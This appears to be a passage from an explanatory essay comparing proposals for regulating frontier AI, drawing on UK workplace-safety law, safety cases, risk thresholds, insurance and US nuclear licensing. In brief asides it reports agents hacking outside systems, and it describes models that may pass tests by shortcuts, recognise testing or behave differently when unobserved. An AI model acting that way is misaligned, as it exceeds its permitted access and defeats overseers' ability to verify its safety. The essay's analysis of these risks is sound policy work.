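Amodei has moved some way towards Russell's position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that frontier models should be technically tested and audited "like airplanes", and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of any that fall short. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He thought the most powerful systems might soon resemble weapons-grade nuclear material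 more than aircraft, and would then need tougher rules.

His version of the aircraft rule is weaker than Russell's when the evidence is inconclusive. The government could stop a model if, after hearing from the testers, it found the risk unacceptable. If the testers could not tell either way, the government would apparently have no grounds to stop the model, whereas under Russell's rule the provider could not deploy it.

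On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes every driver slow down in dangerous conditions without stopping the race. He hoped that spending an extra year or two on safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

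Russell replied in The Guardian that safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown allows. According to InternetUA, he asked readers to imagine Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year in the mere hope that the tests would be finished by then. A slowdown would still leave developers working to a timetable, whereas certification would make them wait for the test results. Amodei's essay also suggested that models with certain capabilities should need certificates of safety, which Russell regarded as much the same as his own proposal.

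David Robinson's call for layered safeguards only partly belongs with these proposals, because he asks for careful practice rather than proof. Amodei made a similar point in a television interview in September. He compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, that together let little through, 龙 reported in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. This works only if the holes are in different places, and safeguards that are all trained into the same model may share a weakness.

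### Eighty deaths a year

Russell's limit for human extinction, one chance in 100 million per year, sounds extreme. Multiplied by the number of people who would die, it is less so:

expected deaths per year = 1/100,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 people = 80

Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year. The limit even looks lenient compared with the accepted risk of a nuclear meltdown, which Russell has given as one in a million a year. If each of the world's 440 or so reactors had exactly that risk, and every meltdown killed 10,000 people (a hypothetical and rather high figure), the expected toll would be about four deaths a year.

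In his reply to Amodei, Russell applied the same limit to the loss of control over superintelligent systems. He said some heads of AI companies put that risk far higher, at one in ten or one in five. Miotti cites a 2023 interview in which Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These estimates presumably cover the technology's whole development and not a single year, so they should be compared with Russell's limit over a longer period. Over a century, his limit of one in 100 million a year adds up to about one in a million, which is still 100,000 times lower than one in ten. No one can measure a risk as small as one in 100 million for an AI system, but a developer whose own chief executive puts the danger at one in ten can tell without a precise measurement that it does not meet the limit.

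Expected deaths are a poor measure of how bad extinction would be, though. If the world tolerated as many expected deaths from AI as from traffic, it would accept about a one in 6,700 chance of extinction each year, or roughly 1.5% per century. Few people would agree to that. After a road accident, people can compensate the victims' families and redesign the junction. Extinction would leave nobody to do either, and it would prevent all future lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is far smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone.

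Counting future people greatly increases the expected loss. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and each living 80 years, about 100 trillion people would be still to come. The expected loss from an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million would then be a million lives a year instead of 80. Philosophers disagree about whether the loss of people who would never exist should count this way.

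Counting expected deaths can also make Russell's limit look much too strict. About 60 million people die each year. If delaying AI by a year meant failing to prevent just 1% of those deaths, the delay would lead to 600,000 deaths, or 7,500 times the 80 that the limit allows. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths among people now alive should then accept a yearly extinction risk of about one in 13,000 to avoid the delay. To defend a limit of one in 100 million, one has to appeal to future generations or to consent. An AI catastrophe would kill people who have never used an AI system and who, unlike a patient taking a new drug in the hope of a cure, have not accepted its risks.

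### The missing criterion

In a damaging concession, Russell told the Senate that nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. Regulators also have no approved design for a safe model like those they have for standard nuclear plants. He said the existing methods of making models safer through further training are so porous that, if they were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

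A rule that products must meet "specified safety criteria" cannot be applied until someone specifies the criteria. Russell proposes red lines, a short list of behaviours that no system may show. In 2023 the list included self-replication, breaking into other computers, helping with biological weapons and defaming real people. The 2026 list of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he leads, added impersonating humans. A company whose product crossed a red line would have to take it off the market. Russell told Fortune (2023) that this "puts the existential risk on the company".

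An advantage of red lines is that people can recognise a breach. An investigator does not need a theory of superintelligence to establish whether a model copied itself to another server. Russell says the lines are necessary but not sufficient, so a system that respected them all could still be dangerous. He expects the main benefit of this technology-forcing rule to be indirect, because companies would have to learn to predict and control their models to stay in business.

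Such rules would also catch systems that pose no existential threat. In 2023 ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal involving an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. No developer could promise that its chatbot would never make such claims, so a rule against defamation, applied literally, would have removed every popular chatbot from the market over a harm that courts already handle by awarding damages. Russell later suggested different limits for different harms, such as one impersonation a month. This solves some of the problem, but it works best for minor harms, which happen often enough to be counted.

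The most serious red lines are harder to apply in advance. An investigator can confirm that a model has replicated itself, but before release the developer would have to show that it never will. Whether a model will cross a red line is easier to test than whether it is safe in general, because the question is narrower, but passing a series of tests still does not prove that it never will.

### The price of abstaining

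Opponents think "so be it" dismisses the loss of new medicines too easily. Amodei has a personal reason to care about that loss. His father died of hepatitis C when treatment cured about 40% of patients, and a few years later a new drug cured about 95%. In the September interview, he rejected a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar that would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, arguing that the medical breakthroughs would never come under the ban.

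That bill, as 龙 describes it, is a ban with severe penalties. A conditional rule only delays the benefits, provided that someone eventually produces the evidence. If Russell is right that the current way of building AI systems cannot support guarantees, the delay will last until researchers find another way, and he suggests no date for that in his testimony. He lists several lines of research that might lead to provably safe systems, but all of them were far from ready in 2023.

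Aguirre replies that people can have almost everything they want from AI without the dangerous kind. He would encourage what he calls Tool AI, systems that lack at least one of his three dangerous properties. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go extremely well but can do nothing else. A general assistant could be safe enough if it only answered questions. Such tools could do a great deal for medicine. But "almost everything" could exclude important benefits, because nobody knows how many of the cures Amodei hopes for would need a system that is general, capable and autonomous at once.

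Russell also disputes that strict approval holds an industry back. At the webinar he cited the Boeing 737 Max 8, two of which crashed and killed 346 people. By his estimate the affair cost about $80 billion, and the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus. Stellar Moments reports that he blamed Boeing for bypassing airworthiness certification, but the FAA had certified the aircraft, relying heavily on Boeing's own engineers. The crashes are good evidence that weak scrutiny can cost a company more than it saves. They also show that a certificate is worth little if the regulator leaves the checking to the applicant. Regulators would be constantly tempted to do that with AI, because the companies employ most of the experts.

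His other example was early domestic electricity, which caused so many fires that insurers set up their own testing organisation, Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers wanted safe wiring because they paid for the fires. For the same reason, Russell wants AI companies to bear full liability, alongside approval before release. This method suits fires, which are common enough for an insurer to price, but no insurer could pay for human extinction or survive it.

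### Rivals who carry on

A single developer can always obey the conditional rule, but doing so may not make anyone safer. If a competitor releases a similar model the next month, the public faces much the same danger, and the developer that held back has lost its customers.

Anthropic's history shows how strong this pressure is. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Miotti objected at the time that the policy let the company break its promise if it judged a rival dangerous enough. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones went on, and that a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements without the rest of the industry. Even so, Fortune reported in September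 that Anthropic had paused some training after its agents hacked outside systems.

The argument about careful developers may be true. It depends on whether a careful company's presence reduces danger across the field by more than its own models increase it, and nobody has measured either effect. Every developer can also make this argument, because each can regard itself as the careful one.

Russell told NDTV that nearly all the heads of the leading AI companies admit the risk is enormous and say in private, "I wish I could stop". This is hearsay from a campaigner, though Amodei's public call for a slower pace makes it more believable. If it is accurate, competitive pressure is a reason for a law rather than an objection to one, because a company that cannot risk waiting alone could wait if the same rule held back all its domestic rivals.

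In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Russell calls the argument about China misplaced, since China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world". But a government can strictly regulate the output of public chatbots and still let its laboratories build more powerful systems.

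A country that requires proof that medicines are safe protects its own patients whatever its neighbours do. A strict AI rule would likewise protect it from harms that depend on local use, such as bad medical advice. But an engineered pathogen or a system that escapes control could reach it from any country able to build one, so its safety depends on the least careful of them. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Russell and Aguirre would enforce limits through AI chips, which only a handful of companies can make.

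## Positions between a guarantee and no requirement

British employers must reduce each workplace risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They do not have to guarantee safety, but they cannot escape their duties by saying that perfect safety is impossible. Safety engineers call this principle ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". A legislature could apply it to AI. It could also require developers to present a reasoned argument for safety or buy insurance, or it could set a risk limit that guides decisions without settling them. All these approaches are hard to apply to a system whose safety nobody can judge.

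### The coal mine test

ALARP goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner who omits a precaution has the burden of proving "a gross disproportion" between the two. Parliament later built the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 around the phrase "reasonably practicable".

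The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, does not consider whether a particular firm can afford a precaution. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. For the many cases in between, inspectors usually look at good practice, meaning precautions that HSE has already accepted for similar risks. If a new technology has no good practice of its own, its owner must follow whatever existing practice fits, look for further precautions, and take them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

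This weighing sets no ceiling on risk, because a very dangerous activity may also be very expensive to improve. HSE therefore added limits, first for nuclear power stations after the Sizewell B inquiry of the 1980s and then, in 2001, for industry in general. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. For members of the public who bear a risk for society's sake, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for either group and rarely asks for further precautions. Risks in between are tolerable if they are ALARP. HSE treats the figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in British construction, the death rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000.

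The limits for individuals fit badly with a disaster that would kill everyone. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, each person's risk of dying that way would also be 1 in 10,000, which is just within HSE's limit for the public. HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many victims. At a single industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people should not be likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. One common way to extend such a limit is to reduce the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths:

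permitted yearly frequency = 1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion

Russell's limit of one in 100 million is 10,000 times stricter than the first figure and 8,000 times looser than the second. Neither figure settles the limit for AI, since HSE meant its rule on multiple deaths for major industrial sites. In an older guide on nuclear risk, which the nuclear regulator ONR still publishes, HSE also warned that the same limits need not apply to every industry, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

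### Ninety-three thousand pounds

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how to weigh cost against risk, using 2003 prices. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE values each death prevented at £1,336,800 and each injury at less, which puts the total harm at about £37.1 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years:

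expected harm = £37.1 million × 1/100,000 × 25 = about £9,300

upper limit on reasonable spending = £9,300 × 10 = £93,000

The multiplier of 10 is the disproportion factor, which weights the decision towards safety. No formula sets it, but as a rule of thumb, HSE inspectors of nuclear sites started with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 10, the plant's owner would have to pay for a £60,000 device that removed the risk, even though it cost more than six times the expected benefit, but could refuse one that cost £500,000.

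The answer depends heavily on the estimated chance of an explosion. If it were 1 in 1,000 a year, the owner might have to spend £9.3 million. Engineers can narrow the range of estimates for a chemical plant by studying how often its valves and pipes fail. For the AI model with broad knowledge of biology, two honest estimates could differ by far more than a factor of 100, so the calculation could justify almost any level of spending.

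When nobody can calculate a risk but there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur, HSE inspectors assume a credible bad scenario and regulate as though it were true. The reason may be a resemblance to a known danger or a sound theory of how the harm would happen. For example, they control a chemical that may cause cancer as strictly as one that does. An AI regulator could likewise assume that the biology model gives effective help with pathogens, and require the developer to vet customers, monitor use and protect the model from theft.

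This avoids the need for a probability, but the regulator must still know which precautions work. If it can't trust any of them, HSE's policy allows a ban. Such bans are rare. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a chemical used to make dyes, in 1967 because it was a potent carcinogen and very difficult to contain. That is an imperfect precedent for frontier models, since scientists already knew that the chemical caused cancer.

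ALARP is also relevant to Russell's argument that AI companies have chosen the wrong way to build their product. HSE can reject a design, or stop work on it, if a safer one would be reasonably practicable. But if "the very essence or ethos of the business" depends on the more dangerous design, inspectors have to accept that design and ask how to reduce its risks. HSE expects this exception to apply rarely, but a company that sells general-purpose language models would surely claim it.

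In the nuclear industry, critics say that ALARP has made regulators and operators too cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned, complained of a "ratchet" that demands ever lower risks for negligible benefit. Its best example is the target for radiation that reaches the public. Regulators took HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year and divided it by the assumed chance of a fatal cancer, 5% for each sievert of radiation:

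0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, or 135 times the target, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The target is not a legal limit, and an operator may exceed it when further cuts are not reasonably practicable. But the taskforce found that operators were often reluctant to defend doing so.

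Lawyers also disagree about the test itself. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a judge in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The taskforce wanted to replace it with ordinary proportionality. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define the term in legislation and to have experts clarify by June what counts as tolerable risk. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the clarifications were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

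### Safety cases and the people who write them

Companies that run highly hazardous operations often have to explain in a safety case why their precautions are enough. A safety case consists of a claim about safety, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, note that the nuclear, car and aviation industries all use safety cases. A safety case suits a new technology because the regulator does not have to know in advance what good evidence would look like. The developer proposes the evidence, and the regulator decides whether it supports the claim.

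In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main arguments a frontier developer could make for the safety of its system. One is that the system lacks the ability to do the harm, an argument that gets weaker as models improve. The developer of the biology model might ask novices to plan laboratory work, some with the model and some with only a search engine, and show that the model made no difference. The testers would have to try hard to bring out the model's abilities, because a criminal might ask better questions than the novices or train the model further.

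If the model can help someone cause harm, the developer may argue that safeguards prevent it. The developer might filter requests, monitor accounts and hire specialists to try to get past these protections. If the specialists fail, that is good evidence that the safeguards work, provided they were as skilled and persistent as real attackers. The argument is very weak for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the filters.

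The remaining argument is that the system can be trusted because it reliably avoids doing harm, even though it is capable of it and has few outside restraints. The developer would have to show that good behaviour in tests continues when nobody is watching. This is the hardest of the three arguments to support, because the model may have passed the tests by a shortcut, like the talking toy, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues also describe a more distant possibility, in which people rely on the judgement of other AI systems that they have already found trustworthy.

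Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems, thinks safety cases encourage bad thinking. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and explain away evidence that it is not. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe by working out how each accident could happen, and then to design out the causes, starting early in development. A safety case written after the design is finished comes too late to change much.

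The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports her point. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

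Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and saved the aircraft. He recommended short documents that the operators write and use themselves, and suggested renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that a separate team write a case against the AI system, so that the regulator can weigh the two cases as a court would. Defenders of safety cases can also point out that any applicant for approval wants to pass, whatever the format. With a written argument, a critic can at least see where the weak steps are.

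This reply is sound in principle, but the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without checking it properly. His call for short, practical documents also had little effect on the nuclear industry. In 2026 the UK government described nuclear safety cases as "excessively detailed" and said that consultants produced them to tick boxes for regulators. An opposing team would be a better check on an AI developer than a second signature, provided it had full access to the model and did not depend on the developer for future work.

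### Limits that inform but do not decide

A safety case needs a standard to meet, and the obvious candidate is a risk threshold, which limits the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that this is the ideal standard, but they would not yet use it to decide whether a model is released. Companies already use capability thresholds, which require extra precautions once a model can do some dangerous task. These are easier to test, but they are less principled because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

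Their proposal therefore combines the two. A company or, preferably, a regulator first chooses an acceptable level of risk. Analysts then trace the steps from a model's capabilities to harm and work out how capable the model can become before the risk exceeds that level. The resulting capability threshold is the main guide for decisions.

The earlier example used an invented figure of 1,000 attempts a year to misuse the biology model. If the safeguards stop all but one, a limit of one outbreak in a million years allows the model's help to turn at most one in a million of the attempts that get through from a failure into a success. No trial with volunteers could detect so small an effect. If there are really 10,000 attempts a year and the safeguards stop the same share, the permitted effect is ten times smaller. In practice the developer would have to choose a cruder standard, such as requiring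 that novices with the model do no better than novices with a search engine.

Koessler and colleagues argue against relying on the estimates because there have been few incidents to learn from and experts do not understand well why models fail. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about terrorists. And a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate experts about each step, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single expert can steer the overall estimate.

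Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about how much risk to allow. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industrial rules in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. It is also unclear what to compare a new model with. If companies may assume that their rivals will release something equally dangerous, each can count its own model as adding no risk.

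A threshold can still be useful when it doesn't by itself determine whether a system is released. A company that commits to a limit before testing cannot easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. An estimate above the limit could oblige the company to run more tests or tell the regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. If the regulator had no such power, the company could note the result and release the system anyway. Koessler and colleagues would even let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax, if the benefits are large or there are good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. That is reasonable for an honest company with a poor estimate, but a careless company could use the same exception as an excuse to keep a threshold that really is too lax.

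### Letting insurers set the price

An insurer must price a danger even when regulators cannot say how much of it is acceptable. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that AI law should make use of insurers' pricing, as American nuclear law does. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for catastrophes its models cause, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it. The same rules would cover some near misses.

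Liability alone would not make developers careful enough, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. There is also a selection effect. The companies that most underestimate the danger are likely to invest most boldly and win the market. An insurance premium makes them pay in advance for a risk they may not believe in. With a cap of $200 billion and a one in 1,000 chance of a maximum loss each year, the expected cost would be:

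$200 billion × 1/1,000 = $200 million a year

An insurer would charge more than this to cover its expenses and its own uncertainty. If it charged lower premiums to developers with better safeguards, developers would have a reason to improve their safeguards, even though no law listed them.

Trout also expects insurers to study the risks, inspect the companies and press for stricter rules. Insurers often neglect such work because rivals benefit from it without paying. But they have to pool their money to cover the largest risks, which leaves few rivals to benefit. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers damage to the public, sends specialist engineers to inspect power plants. A second insurer, owned by the plant owners, requires its members to join an industry body that also inspects them. When one company ignored that body's warnings, the body took them to the company's board and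 the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The nuclear precedent gives only limited support for using insurance as a substitute for safety standards. American nuclear plants had both insurance and a government licence, so their record does not show what insurers could achieve alone. Trout accepts that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. Nuclear insurers could also study pumps, pipes and operators whose failures engineers understood. Because there have been so few AI disasters, AI insurers would need a theory of how models cause harm, and Stanovsky and colleagues deny that anyone has one. Insurers can still set a price without such a theory, but it may be little more than a guess.

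Insurance also has an upper limit. At HSE's 2003 valuation, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost more than £1.3 trillion in deaths alone, several times the $200 billion that Trout mentions as a possible cap. Trout argues that a much higher cap would only make developers do less, not make them more careful. Russell might regard that as a benefit. When Congress set up the nuclear scheme in 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident, so the government promised another $500 million and the law capped liability at the total. Trout likewise looks to the government to cover AI risks that no insurer can take on. Taxpayers would then carry part of the risk, and the developer would pay for that part only if the government charged a realistic premium.

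### When the evidence is missing

Suppose the biology model's tests are inconclusive. The specialists got some useful answers but cannot tell whether these would help anyone in a real laboratory.

If the law required a regulator to accept a safety case before release, the developer could not release the model, because the evidence would not support the claim. If the company wrote the safety case for its own managers, the managers could release the model anyway. A binding risk threshold would also stop the release if the developer had to prove that the risk was below it. Koessler and colleagues' version would stop it only if the model crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards or a regulator used a veto.

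Under ALARP, the regulator would usually allow the release with conditions. It would assume the answers were dangerous and require every precaution unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It would forbid the model only if it judged the risk intolerable or had no confidence that any precautions would work.

Strict liability would let the developer release the model without guaranteeing its safety, but the developer would have to pay for any harm the model caused. Compulsory insurance would also allow release, as long as an insurer was willing to sell a policy. If every insurer refused and the government did not step in, the developer could not lawfully release the model, even though no official had judged it unsafe.

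## What nuclear regulators require a plant to show

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the regulator to find that a nuclear plant will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define "adequate", and the law does not require the plant's owner to guarantee its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission was the regulator until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Both have asked applicants for reasonable assurance of adequate protection, a phrase close to the one in the earlier version of the California AI bill.

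Opponents of the Maine Yankee plant challenged this standard in the 1970s. They and the owner agreed that a year at the plant's boundary would expose someone to about as much radiation as a return flight between New York and Los Angeles, and that nobody had proved such a dose harmless. The opponents wanted the regulator to reopen the case and justify the remaining risk. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to order this in *Citizens for Safe Power v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The judges wrote that the Act did not demand perfect assurances and that "neither present technology nor public policy admit of such a standard". The owner still had to satisfy the regulator before running the plant.

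A plant owner cannot avoid providing adequate protection by arguing that it is too expensive. The D.C. Circuit held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) that the NRC must set and enforce that level of safety without considering cost, although it need not aim for "zero risk". The NRC may also order improvements beyond that level, and it may consider cost only for those. British inspectors, who require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), consider cost much earlier.

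In 1983 the NRC adopted a trial figure for such improvements of $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation avoided, a rem being a hundredth of a sievert. With the 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert that British regulators assume, this values each death prevented at:

$1,000 ÷ (0.01 × 0.05) = $2 million

### A list of accidents

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that engineers had to recognise every accident that could release a dangerous amount of radioactive material, make each one very unlikely, and protect the public if one happened anyway. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, explains that engineers could not yet calculate the probabilities, so they assumed severe conditions and worked out whether the plant would withstand them.

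Engineers call the accidents on this list design-basis accidents. In a November 2025 report on nuclear licensing for the AI Now Institute, the safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf define them as accidents that a plant must withstand without harm to people or the environment. In one of the best known, the largest cooling pipe snaps and the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The applicant has to show that emergency pumps would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 1,204°C (2,200°F). This limit is well below the metal's melting point of about 1,850°C because hot steam makes the metal brittle long before it melts. The applicant must also assume that the grid has failed and that one part of the emergency system does not work, so the plant needs at least two sets of pumps.

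Plants put several barriers between the fuel and the public, an approach called defence in depth. In most American reactors, metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel holds the tubes and the cooling water, and a reinforced concrete building surrounds the vessel. If the pumps fail and the fuel melts, the building may still contain the radioactive material. NRC inspectors based at the plants check that the operators test their equipment on schedule and repair what breaks.

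The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with all its regulations provides adequate protection, though it can demand more when someone discovers a new hazard. Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result in the Maine Yankee case but did not want the court to endorse the idea that compliance alone is enough. His concern was reasonable, because the regulations may not cover an accident that nobody anticipated.

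The North Anna plant in Virginia shows how margins can make up for a mistake in the list. While digging the foundations, its builders found an inactive geological fault. The regulator decided the design did not need to change, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976). In August 2011 an earthquake on a different fault shook the plant harder than its designers had allowed for. One of the four emergency generators broke down, but both reactors shut down safely and inspectors found little damage.

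Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had similar margins and barriers, but in March 1979 a valve stuck open and let cooling water leak away. The operators, who had not trained for this situation, were misled by their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. About half the core melted, but the building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Engineers had concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes and paid much less attention to slow leaks, which give operators time to make the accident worse. The NRC did not set out how it would deal with accidents more severe than those on the list until its *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985).

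### Multiplying failures

In October 1975 the NRC published WASH-1400, a study of reactor risks led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. It introduced probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how often each part of a plant fails and combine the estimates to find the chance of a serious accident.

One of their main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. If all of them must happen together, the analyst multiplies the probabilities.

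An imaginary plant loses power from the grid for several hours once in 20 years and has two diesel generators for backup. Each generator has a 1% chance of failing to start and a 1% chance of starting but then stopping. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the fuel, but the pump has a 5% chance of failing.

chance that one generator fails = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02

chance that both fail = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

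chance of core damage per year = 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Operators can test a plant's parts separately, for example by starting a generator hundreds of times and counting the failures, so nobody has to watch the whole plant for a million years to get this figure. A developer cannot do the same with an AI model, which has no separate parts to test.

The calculation multiplies the two generators' chances of failure as if they were independent, like two dice. But the same mechanic may have serviced both generators and made the same mistake twice, or both may be running on the same bad fuel. If one failure in 20 has a cause that also disables the other generator, the chance of losing both becomes:

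(0.02 × 0.05) + (0.019 × 0.019) = 0.00136

The yearly chance of core damage rises from one in a million to 3.4 in a million. Adding a third identical generator would reduce this only to 2.5 in a million if the shared causes disable all three. If failures were independent, it would reduce the risk fifty-fold, from one in a million to one in 50 million. A generator of a different type, in a different building, would reduce the risk more than a third identical one.

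Some causes disable everything at once. A once-in-10,000-years flood that cuts off the grid and drowns the generators and the pump would add 100 in a million to the yearly risk, and the careful work on generators would hardly matter. At Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site. Twelve of its 13 emergency generators stopped working, and three reactors melted down. The surviving generator, which was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, kept two other reactors safe. A shared cause can also be very small. Seven months before the NRC published WASH-1400, a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama set fire to some insulation while looking for air leaks with a candle. The fire burned more than 1,600 cables, including those for several emergency cooling systems.

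WASH-1400 estimated that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. Critics thought the study greatly overstated the certainty of this figure. Guerra and Khlaaf note that its data on equipment were uncertain and that it overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing. The NRC distanced itself from the study in January 1979. Two months later, Three Mile Island had an accident of a type that WASH-1400 had rated among the most probable. The method then came back into favour. It had been better for finding a plant's weaknesses than for calculating its total risk.

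### The safety goals of 1986

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain what level of safety it was trying to achieve. In 1986 the agency answered that living near a plant should bring "no significant additional risk to life and health". It took this to mean that the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident, for an average person within a mile of the plant, should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The NRC usually assumes that other accidents kill about 5 Americans in 10,000 each year and that cancer kills about 2 in 1,000. The goals are therefore:

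quick death = 5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 2 million per year

fatal cancer = 2/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 500,000 per year

In a town of 50,000 people near a plant, cancer would kill about 100 people a year anyway. The goal would allow the plant to cause one extra death every ten years, or four during a 40-year licence.

It takes long calculations about weather, evacuation and medicine to find out whether a plant meets these goals, so the NRC also uses simpler measures. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. For new designs it accepted a further goal, that the containment building should fail in no more than one such accident in ten. Together they allow:

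1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 failure of containment in 100,000 reactor-years

Stuart Russell says society accepts a yearly meltdown risk of one in a million per plant, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) benchmark for core damage is 100 times higher. The NRC's one-in-a-million figure comes from a guideline for a "large release" of radioactive material. Its staff spent years trying to define that term and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve. The NRC's expert advisers agreed.

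None of these numbers is a condition of a licence. The NRC decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain for that, and that it should use the goals to help judge whether its regulations as a whole were good enough. A plant can lawfully miss a goal if it complies with the regulations. Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates in AI in much the same way, to inform decisions but not determine them. The NRC, however, has much better estimates than exist for AI, and it can also rely on its regulations.

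### Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the NRC's benchmark, one would expect:

20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2 core-damage accidents

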